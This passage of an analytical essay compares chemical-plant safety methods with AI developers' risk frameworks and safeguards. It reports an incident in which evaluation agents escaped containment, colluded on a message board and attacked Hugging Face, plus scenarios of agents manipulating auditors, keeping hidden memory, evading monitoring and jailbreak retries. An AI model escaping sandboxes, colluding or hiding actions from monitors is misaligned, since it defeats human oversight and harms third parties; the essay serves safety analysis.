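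Mylius listed six losses and took 18 hazards from an existing threat model. He then focused on one hazard, in which the agent sends confidential data out of the company, and chose four unsafe control actions to examine in detail.

In one scenario, the team shuts the agent down too late. It detects an attempted theft but lets the agent continue, because managers want an important research job finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The team also wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. In another scenario, the human auditor approves harmful work after the agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it. Contributing factors are that the agent can communicate with the auditor, the same auditor keeps reviewing its work, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. The remaining two scenarios concern the agent's memory. A software bug could leave a reset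 incomplete without anyone noticing, or the agent could keep information between tasks in files it has permission to change.

According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case would need to address to give more assurance. The shutdown and auditor scenarios are more interesting because their causes are partly organisational and human. Testing the model alone could not show that the security staff lacked authority. The file scenario shows that a diagram of the model's surroundings can reveal a danger in its behaviour, because the analyst had to ask how each permitted connection could become unsafe.

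The comparison with the original analysis is weak evidence for STPA, however. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was bound to leave causes out. Mylius does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could have found them. Nobody tested whether a group of experts in an ordinary workshop would have found as many in the same system and the same time. Mylius also analysed a hypothetical system, and people who operate a real one might already have known about some of these problems.

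He suggests that a developer test the method by assigning one or two people to a single threat model. They would compare their findings with those of the company's current methods and record the cost. Google ran a similar pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to the pilot's published account, finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but the effort was small for a company of Google's size.

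Developers may object that such an analysis is slow and bureaucratic, or that its results depend on the analyst's judgement. Unstructured workshops depend on judgement at least as much, and they leave less of a record for others to check. Slowness is a more serious problem in an industry that releases models every few months. Mylius answers that a team can begin with the worst losses and reuse much of the control diagram for the next model. His proposed trial could test whether this would be quick enough.

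STPA would not reveal that a developer's next model had an unexpected ability. The method takes a threat model as an input, and Mylius's analysis assumed that somebody had already written one. STPA is better suited to finding new routes to a known kind of loss than to finding kinds of harm that nobody has considered.

### Risks that nobody has listed

SaferAI's study scored companies on whether they commit to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, for example by letting skilled testers explore a model without a fixed target. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10%, most of them near zero. Amazon and G42 indicated that such testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no framework aimed at finding risks outside the existing categories. No company clearly committed to using its testers' discoveries to update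 its risk models.

Anthropic described open-ended testing of this kind in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for practices missing from a company's framework, because the company might have stopped using them. The low scores therefore show that almost no developer had promised to look for unknown risks, not that developers never look. A company that had made no such promise could stop looking without breaking its framework.

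The frameworks are also weak on known risks. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those. Under the criteria that OpenAI and Meta publish, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is questionable, because the least understood risks are usually the hardest to measure. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers research on them immature. In process safety, knowing little about a reaction is a reason to study it further before building the plant.

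Threat modelling is therefore a partial analogue of a HAZOP under the four-part test. It does some of the same job, and the better examples connect a harm to the abilities that would make it possible. But published accounts rarely show how a team decides that its search for hazards is complete, or what would prompt it to search again. Legal pressure is growing, and Touzet and colleagues note that the EU Code of Practice explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

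### Competence on a plant

A HAZOP depends heavily on what its participants know. If none of them knows that a certain valve tends to stick, applying the guide word "more" will not reveal it. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore specifies how much each person should know, using four levels of competence in each of 18 topics. A person at level 1 is aware of the topic, at level 2 can perform routine tasks with occasional supervision, at level 3 works independently and often coaches others, and at level 4 is an expert who sets standards for the organisation. A matrix assigns each of 24 roles a level in every topic or marks the topic as not applicable.

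| Topic | Operator | Technical authority | Process safety lead | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety concepts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Hazard identification and risk assessment | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hazards specific to the operation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Management of change | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The chief executive needs only awareness of hazard identification but must be proficient in the concepts of process safety. A proficient person can explain process safety issues to other leaders and relate past accidents to the company's own arrangements. Even finance and procurement staff need level 1 in hazard identification, because their decisions affect what the plant can buy and whom it can hire.

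An AI developer might copy features of two of the roles. The first is the technical authority, who owns the company's technical standards and should not be responsible for its commercial performance. This separates judgements about safety from the pressure to finish on time. The second is a board member with specific competence in process safety, which several accident reviews have recommended. The Centre compares this to having people with financial training on a board.

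People reach the higher levels mainly through practice. Under the Centre's 2020 guide, someone at level 1 in hazard identification should know terms such as "cause" and "control" and perhaps observe a study. At level 2, they take an active part in several studies. People at level 3 lead studies and choose the right method. To reach that level, they prepare and carry out many studies and might take a course for HAZOP leaders. An expert at level 4 develops the company's risk criteria and gains experience in different organisations. The scheme is only guidance, and companies may adapt it to their own roles.

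*Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) covers electronic and programmable systems on which safety depends, including their software, which is a field closer to AI. Examples are an offshore platform's emergency shutdown system and an aircraft's flight controls. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued the guidance with the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the British Computer Society. Employers are not required to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with British law.

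Guidance from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) contains 15 principles for a competence management system. The employer lists the tasks that safety depends on, sets criteria for each role, and assesses people against them. The assessors also need to be assessed. Staff should do only the work they have been assessed as competent to do, and the employer should empower them to refuse anything else. The principles also apply to senior managers up to director level, who need to understand how their decisions affect safety.

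HSE does not accept a certificate as a substitute for the employer's own assessment, because the certificate may show only what somebody remembered just after a course. Competence in one job may not carry over to another. For example, a programmer who can safely write software for a car's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. Competence can also fade without the person noticing, through bad habits or because the technology has changed, so each assessment has an expiry date.

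### What AI developers have in its place

A required standard for the people who run evaluations would be a closer analogue than security training or safety drills, since their results determine which safeguards a model gets. So would compulsory training for the executives who approve releases. SaferAI's study did not look for either, and a company could well have an internal standard for evaluators that it has never published. There is not yet a confirmed example of either practice to compare with the Safety Centre's matrix.

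More is known about which posts exist than about what expertise they require. SaferAI's study scored companies on whether they have a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Creating such a post does not ensure that the person who fills it is competent. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about outside auditors, noting that a company can earn full credit for promising to use them and then choose people without enough expertise.

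The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. The law firm BCLP reports in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code calls for responsibility for overseeing systemic risks to be clearly assigned, at senior management level where appropriate. This makes someone responsible for competence, which several of the frameworks do not do.

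The Code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint an appropriately qualified evaluator. A shortage of qualified evaluators can therefore release a developer from the duty to have an external evaluation. By contrast, HSE's principles require an employer with no competent person available to postpone the work rather than assign it to someone who lacks the competence.

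Competence requirements at AI developers remain partial. The Code's provisions are the best evidence of an analogue to process safety management's requirements, since they require evaluations and call for qualified people to perform them. Evidence is missing on how developers judge whether their own staff are competent.

### Whether the field is too young

An AI developer could reply that the field has no settled methods in which to certify people. Touzet and colleagues describe the science of measuring AI as underdeveloped. HAZOP leaders learn a method that has changed slowly, and they can practise it on hundreds of similar pipes, whereas the techniques for testing AI models change with each generation. An examination written two years ago might cover tests that current models pass easily. A formal qualification could also keep out capable people with unusual backgrounds, on whom a new field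 depends.

This is a good argument against a professional licence for AI evaluators today, but a much weaker one against the kind of system that HSE describes. HSE lets employers write their own criteria for competence, try them out and revise them when the technology changes. It gave the rapid arrival of new technology as a reason for managing competence formally, because managers could no longer assume that they knew from long acquaintance what their staff could do.

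Some of the necessary knowledge is also settled enough to check. A developer could list the basic techniques that some of Anthropic's evaluations had omitted, and an assessor could watch an evaluator use them on a model whose abilities are already known. A list would not have helped if the cause was haste rather than ignorance, and Anthropic itself blamed haste for lowering the quality of tests. In its guidance, HSE asks employers to find out whether time pressure caused a failure before they blame a person's competence.

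Executives need to know even less of the unsettled science. The person who approves a release doesn't have to design an evaluation, just as the chief executive of a chemical company doesn't have to lead a HAZOP. But they should know that testers may have found no hazard only because they didn't try hard enough, and should be able to ask what the testers tried.

The reply is strongest at level 4. The Safety Centre expects its experts to have worked on many hazard studies in different organisations, and few people can have comparable experience with dangerous AI models. Hazard analysis may be an exception, because developers can hire specialists from other industries. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks, although they would then have to learn from the developer's staff how the models and surrounding systems work.

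## Engineering safeguards and layers of protection

After a hazard study shows how an accident could happen, a plant's engineers first ask whether they can remove the hazard, and then design equipment to contain what remains. Most of the safeguards that AI developers describe in their frameworks, such as security measures and limits on use, belong to the second stage.

### Inherently safer design

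In 1977 Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, or such high temperatures and pressures. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* quotes Kletz's description of it as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment".

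In a 2012 article for the magazine CEP, Dennis Hendershot of the CCPS describes a safety feature as inherent if nobody can change or defeat it without changing the process itself. A plant that keeps no chlorine cannot have a chlorine leak, whatever its operators do. A chlorine detector offers weaker protection, because it can break or someone can switch it off.

Designers' four main strategies are to substitute a less dangerous material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions and simplify the plant. The IChemE Safety Centre lists elimination separately as a fifth. The plant examples below come from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, and the last column applies Hendershot's test to the nearest AI practice.

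| Strategy | On a plant | At an AI developer | Does it remove the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Clean with detergent and water instead of a solvent | Train the model on data without the dangerous material | Possibly, if the model cannot recover the knowledge |
| Minimise | Use smaller equipment that holds less hazardous material | Withhold tools, and keep secrets out of the model's instructions | Yes, but only where the restriction applies |
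| Moderate | Store natural gas cold, at atmospheric pressure | Limit how many requests a user can make or how long an agent can run | No, but it can limit the harm |
| Simplify | Fit couplings that cannot join a nitrogen line to a breathing-air line | Give an agent no permission to change files it only needs to read | Yes, for that route to harm |

Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to what Kletz had in mind, because users cannot trick a model into revealing something it never learned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends cleaning the data because attackers can extract training material from a model's weights. But the model may still get the missing material in other ways. A user can paste it into a conversation, an agent can look it up online, and a capable model may work it out from ordinary science. Only testing can show whether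 the hazard is gone, and the tests should include a version of the model with search tools.

Developers also have to make this choice early. Hendershot says the best opportunities for inherently safer technology come in early research and development, although he thinks it is never too late to make some difference. It is far easier for an AI developer to leave material out of a training run than to remove the resulting knowledge afterwards.

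Sometimes the property that makes a product dangerous also makes it useful. Hendershot's example is petrol, which is useful because it burns. Knowledge of software flaws is similar, since defenders need it to repair systems and attackers use it to break in. A developer that wants to sell a model for security work cannot filter that knowledge out.

Withholding tools is more certain but narrower. An agent with no network connection cannot send a company's files over the internet, however badly it behaves. But the same model becomes dangerous again when another customer connects it to a browser, and anyone who steals the weights can give it any tool. Simpler permissions have similar limits. In Mylius's example, taking away the agent's permission to change certain files would stop it from storing information there between tasks but would not change its abilities.

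Keeping secrets out of a model's instructions is a clear example of minimisation, since a password that isn't in the instructions can't leak from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises developers to put nothing critical in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request, because users may be able to read it.

Two common measures are less inherent than they look. Limiting a model to vetted users works like a fence around a tank, keeping people away from the hazard without removing it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the model, but it fails Hendershot's test because the knowledge usually remains and users can sometimes get round the refusal by rewording the request (a jailbreak).

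Reducing one hazard can increase another. A plant may have to run at a higher temperature and pressure to keep a smaller stock of a toxic chemical, or choose between a flammable solvent and a toxic one. AI developers face a similar conflict over records of what users and agents do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping fewer of them so that less can leak, but anyone monitoring for misuse needs those records.

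Kletz complained that plant designers had never thought about the size of their stocks of hazardous material and had accepted whatever the design called for. Much the same complaint could be made about a developer that trains a model on all the data it can get and afterwards tests it for dangerous abilities. The developer might object that inherently safer design has little to offer when capability is the whole point of its product, but Kletz did not propose banning plants with large stocks, and he accepted that safer alternatives might often prove impossible.

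### The hierarchy of controls

Process engineers use a version of the hierarchy of controls with four levels. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as a wall around a tank, work without any device having to act. Active measures include alarms, automatic shutdowns and sprinklers. Procedural measures depend on people following rules, training and emergency plans. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable but expects a good safety programme to use all four. He acknowledges that the boundaries are vague. Engineers may disagree about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or passively protected, but he doesn't think the answer matters.

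AI safeguards fit these levels fairly well. An isolated computer for testing a dangerous model is a passive safeguard, because the isolation works even if nobody detects an attack. Automatic filters and usage monitoring are active safeguards, while rules for users and checks on customers are procedural. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere all list refusals and output monitoring in their frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. These measures can fail even if the model's capabilities don't change, so a developer that relies on them needs to know how often they fail.

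### How layer-of-protection analysis works

Process engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, to decide whether a plant has enough protection. The method spread after the CCPS published a book on it in 2001. The analyst takes one accident scenario, often from a HAZOP, estimates how often its cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If the result exceeds the company's target, the plant needs better protection. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the estimates as conservative, and analysts often round them to the nearest power of ten.

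Suppose the level control on a storage tank fails once in ten years, and three independent layers stand between that failure and an accident.

| Event or layer | Frequency or chance of failure | Accident frequency with this layer in place |
|---|---|---|
| The level control fails | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| An operator responds to an alarm | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| A separate switch stops the pump | 1 in 10 | Once in 1,000 years |
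| An automatic system shuts the inlet valve | 1 in 100 | Once in 100,000 years |

The calculation gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year. The analyst can also allow for other conditions necessary for an accident. Spilled fuel kills people only if it ignites while somebody is nearby, so an analyst estimating deaths may also multiply by the probabilities of ignition and of someone being present.

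Primatech counts a safeguard as a layer of protection only if it is effective, independent and auditable, and notes that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another. For example, an alarm that relies on the tank's level gauge is no use in a scenario that begins when the gauge sticks.

Independence matters because one shared part can make the calculated accident rate far too low. Suppose the second and third layers in the example, and the operator, all have to close the same valve, and the valve sticks once in every 200 attempts. Whenever it sticks, all three layers fail together. The tank would then have an accident about once in 2,000 years, instead of once in 100,000. Improving the sensors and alarms would barely lower that rate.

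Real studies contain such mistakes. In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, England, overfilled for about 26 minutes before the vapour cloud ignited. British regulators later reviewed LOPA studies from similar sites, and Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe the errors in them. Analysts had linked causes to layers inconsistently. Some had taken the probability of ignition from data on offshore blowouts, which have little bearing on petrol vapour spreading across a tank farm. One engineer knew that his company had always used the same error rates but didn't know where they came from.

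Chambers and Pearson also warn that several databases may contain the same figure because each copied it from the same source. Apparent agreement between databases can therefore be another failure of independence. The accuracy of a LOPA calculation depends on the data and the analyst's judgement, however precise the result looks.

### Where the multiplication fails for AI models

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent, overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI. It compares them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none works perfectly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses the same idea as a formula. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. LOPA multiplies the layers'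 failure probabilities in the same way, but also multiplies by the frequency of the initiating event.

Suppose a developer installs two filters, each of which misses 1 harmful request in 10. (These figures, and the others in this part, are illustrative.) If the filters are independent, both miss 1 request in 100. However, filters trained on similar examples may have the same blind spots. If the second filter misses half of the harmful requests that the first one misses, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 1 request in 20, which is five times as many as a developer who assumed independence would expect. The second filter then only halves the risk, although its own miss rate is 1 in 10.

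The same problem arises when developers combine several methods of making models behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several layers rather than one because no single technique guarantees enough safety. It also examines correlated failures, in which the conditions that make one technique fail make others fail too. Because of such failures, a developer using five techniques may have much less protection than five independent layers would provide.

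Attackers increase the risk further because they can try again. If a determined user has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This exceeds 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 500. The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. It underestimates the risk if the user learns from failures, and overestimates it if every attempt fails for the same lasting reason, such as the model lacking the relevant knowledge.

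Closing accounts helps, but it works much better if the developer can also stop the same person from returning. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account closed. A user with one account then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing it. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 84%.

The number of harmful requests is another difficulty. The three layers in the tank example fail together once in 10,000 times, which is excellent protection against an event that happens once a decade. If an AI service with equally good layers received 1,000 harmful requests a day, one would get through every ten days. Most successful requests would not lead to a catastrophe, because the user might only be curious or might lack the materials or skill to cause one. An analysis would need to include those probabilities, as LOPA includes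 the probability of ignition. But they are hard to estimate and may change as models make up for a user's lack of skill.

A developer can avoid some of these errors by testing the filters together. Testers could send the same attacks through both and count how many get past both, which would reveal shared weaknesses that separate tests miss. HSE advises plants to make their protective systems more independent by using different technologies, manufacturers or software. For an AI developer, that might mean having separate teams build filters from different data. Controls outside the company offer greater independence. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions controls on equipment and reagents, and a supplier that checks its customers is unlikely to fail because of a cleverly worded prompt.

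### Can a model guard itself?

HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a clause from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. The clause bars a safety system from sharing a device with the ordinary control system if the device's failure could both create the dangerous situation and prevent the safety system from responding. A shared level gauge that reads low would do both, because the controls would keep filling the tank and the alarm would not sound.

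An analyst applying the standard used in process plants would not count a model's trained refusals as an independent layer of protection, because when a jailbreak succeeds, the same model has both produced the harmful answer and failed to stop it. Refusals still reduce the number of harmful requests that succeed.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of critical software, make a similar criticism in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They compare relying on adjustments to the model with letting a fox guard a henhouse. They prefer a separate, relatively simple system, called a guard, that watches a few outside signs of danger and intervenes. Operators of a nuclear reactor, for example, can protect the core by measuring temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without knowing everything that happens inside.

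Simple guard programs work well for an agent's actions. Such a program can block every connection to an unapproved address, and engineers can check it thoroughly. Guarding text is harder because no simple program can determine whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the filter, which brings back some of the opacity that the guard was meant to avoid.

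Bloomfield and Rushby report that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. This may be out of date, since version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included "defense in depth" among its goals for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also called it a core principle, though it is harder to show that the layers are independent than to name the principle.

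### Integrity levels and proof tests

The standard IEC 61511 covers systems in chemical plants that detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state, such as by closing a valve. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much risk the function must remove. The ranges below appear on a wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the system is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent use |
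|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column applies to systems that act more often, such as a filter on a popular AI service, which engineers judge by their failures per hour. A set of filters that missed 1 in 10,000 harmful requests would reach SIL 3 in the middle column, but at 1,000 harmful requests a day, it would fail more than 400 times as often as SIL 1 allows in the last column.

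Requiring a safety integrity level (SIL) rating for an AI filter would be unreasonable today. The ratings depend partly on knowing how components fail, and the underlying standard is already stricter with programmable systems and others whose behaviour is not well defined. Developers could still adopt the practice of setting a required failure rate before choosing a safeguard.

The rating also depends on regular proof tests, which look for hidden faults. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and without a test nobody would know it had seized until it had to close. The chance that it has failed grows until the next test, when any fault can be found and repaired. Suppose such a fault develops once in 50 years on average. With a test every year, the average chance of finding the valve broken when it is needed is about 1 in 100. With a test every five years, it is about 1 in 20, so the same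 valve gives a fifth of the protection.

Tests can miss faults too. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of explosion-suppressing powder canisters, which nobody can test without destroying. Engineers therefore have to estimate a test's coverage, the share of hidden faults it would reveal.

Stress tests of AI safeguards do a similar job, but coverage is much harder to establish. A filter's hidden faults are weaknesses to attacks that nobody has tried, rather than physical wear. If testers make 299 attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only if those attempts are representative of what the filter will face. Real attackers choose their methods, share the ones that work and invent new ones. A good result can become outdated even if the model and filter stay the same,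 so the developer has to repeat the test as attacks improve.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues looked for numerical standards of this kind in twelve frameworks. No company scored above 10% for quantitative thresholds on deployment safeguards, and none set a measurable target such as the researchers' example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Even that target would need more detail, because a 1% rate per attempt would offer little protection if users could make 500 attempts. A useful target would also state how much time, skill and access the attacker has.

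Companies did better at describing their aims in words. OpenAI scored 75% for separating the goals of resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to trusted users. Anthropic scored 50%. Its threshold required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but gave no probability. Meta scored 10% for promising to reduce risk to "moderate" levels, which it did not define.

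No company proved that its deployment safeguards met its own thresholds. The best score was 25%, shared by six companies. Amazon and Microsoft promised to evaluate their models again with the safeguards in place. Anthropic and Meta promised stress tests, although Meta's promise covered only models it was not considering for outside release. These tests are sensible, but a developer cannot say whether it has passed unless it has stated how many failures it will accept. Only OpenAI and G42 described outside verification of deployment safeguards in any detail, and both left it optional.

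Scores for security against theft were somewhat higher. Google DeepMind scored 50% for quantitative security thresholds because it links levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND to particular capabilities. Amazon scored 50% for evidence that its security measures were sufficient because it uses formal methods, which are mathematical checks that software meets its specification, for some of those measures. Security probably scored higher partly because encryption and access rules are easier to specify than harmful conversation.

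### Attempts to put numbers on safeguards

Recent work offers ways to calculate the reliability of safeguards, but these fall short of a plant's failure data. The paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require developers to measure how well their safeguards work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody quantifies how much protection a layer adds. It presents a formula, applies it to a worked example, and argues that analysts can correct the result where the layers are not independent. The formula is sound, but its output depends on the miss rate entered for each layer, which someone has to measure against realistic attacks.

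Anthropic's internal method for breaking its own weapons filters aims to match the performance of the company's bug bounty participants. A plant engineer would call this a goal for test coverage. Meeting it doesn't show how often the filters fail, or whether they would stop attackers more skilled than those participants.

Developers may also report measured failure rates in model cards and research papers, which Stelling and colleagues did not score. Such figures would be valuable, especially if they included the number of attempts, the effort put into them and the results for all the layers together. But a result for one model on one date does not commit the developer to a failure rate in the future. A plant's shutdown valve, by contrast, has to meet its required failure rate for as long as the plant runs, and the operator has to stop relying on the valve if a proof test shows that it no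 longer does.

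## Procedures for change, stopping, emergencies and incidents

A shutdown valve that passes every test can still fail to prevent an accident if someone alters the pipework around it, leaves it bypassed after maintenance, or dismisses the alarm. Plants therefore have rules for changing equipment, stopping work, controlling maintenance, responding to emergencies and investigating incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which severely tested AI developers' versions of these procedures.

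### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. Without being told to, the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the evaluation. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

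METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

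The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared service, and take it offline |
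| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

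Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026) highlights this detail from the company's conference presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI thus discovered its own part in the break-in nine days after it began, and told the public a day later.

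### Management of change

The OSHA rule requires employers to review a change to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Before the unit restarts, the employer must train the workers whose jobs the change affects. The rule exempts replacements in kind, such as a new valve with the same specification as the old one, but not temporary changes like the one at Flixborough.

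For an AI developer, the important changes include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), connecting a model to new tools and starting to use it inside the company. Any of these can make an earlier evaluation out of date, but few frameworks specify which changes require a new one. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for specifying how often they evaluate their models. Seven also scored 10% or less for explaining how they account for fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

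The better commitments rely mostly on evaluations at fixed intervals. Microsoft promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months to take account of fine-tuning and new tools. Naver promised a new evaluation every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy earned full marks for combining a fixed interval with a trigger based on computing power. These checks are useful, but a fixed schedule is a poor substitute for management of change because the test may come long after the change. If a company tests every six months and alters its model at a random time, the altered model runs for three months on average before anyone tests it.

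Plants sort changes by risk, so a small one may need a single signature and a large one a full hazard study. This could also work for AI developers, who may object that they change models and software many times a day and can't convene a review each time. Changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together are harder to manage. OpenAI notes in its technical report that security gaps often arise this way over days or weeks. The OSHA rule requires employers to revalidate the hazard analysis of the whole process every five years, which would be far too slow for software. OpenAI's plan to have its own models regularly attack its research environment seems a better fit.

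The restart on July 7 deserved a proper review. OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service and blocked the weaknesses that responders had found, but within about a day agents had reached the internet again. The research model had also changed. It had trained while agents could communicate and go online without permission, and it may have learned to look for such opportunities. A reviewer could have asked how the model had changed, as well as the service.

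That reviewer would have needed information that the people in charge didn't have. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An OpenAI team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff came across it again on June 27.

OpenAI now promises to test models throughout their lives, including those used only internally, to check whether they behave as intended. California's SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover internal use. A review triggered only by a planned release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the attack.

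### Limits at which work must stop

If a reading at a plant goes far enough beyond its safe limit, an automatic system shuts the unit down. Many companies also allow any worker to stop a job that looks unsafe.

Stelling and colleagues scored none of the frameworks' promises to pause development above 50%. OpenAI promised to pause further development at the Critical threshold but did not promise to withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios in Meta's framework. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down.

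Anthropic also scored 50%, for a pledge to pause training that it removed in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do frontier research. The old pledge had a similar exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold without them, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small.

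A refinery could not use this argument to run above its pressure limit, because shutting down protects its neighbours whatever its competitors do. Stopping work on one AI model does not protect people from a similar model made elsewhere, so Anthropic's argument has some merit. But it assumes that competitors are close behind and less careful, which outsiders can't easily check. Every leading company could also make the same argument, in which case none of them would stop.

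OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. By July 25 OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and it delayed other large training runs. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models until October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

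Incidents or staff concerns, rather than a framework's capability thresholds, seem to have prompted most of these pauses. The pauses are good evidence that a company can accept a costly delay without a binding pledge. But a pause that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it, and the company alone decides when the danger has passed.

OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for its October restart than for the one in July. It barred internet access during training, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed. These steps resemble a pre-startup safety review, except that OpenAI checked its own work. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them in October that it had patched all the flaws affecting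 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A rule that OpenAI adopted after the breach comes closer to a plant's automatic shutdown. Software checks the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape, and calls staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The evaluation on June 27 continued because nobody judged it necessary to stop, whereas under the new rule it should stop unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. People still decide, but OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded.
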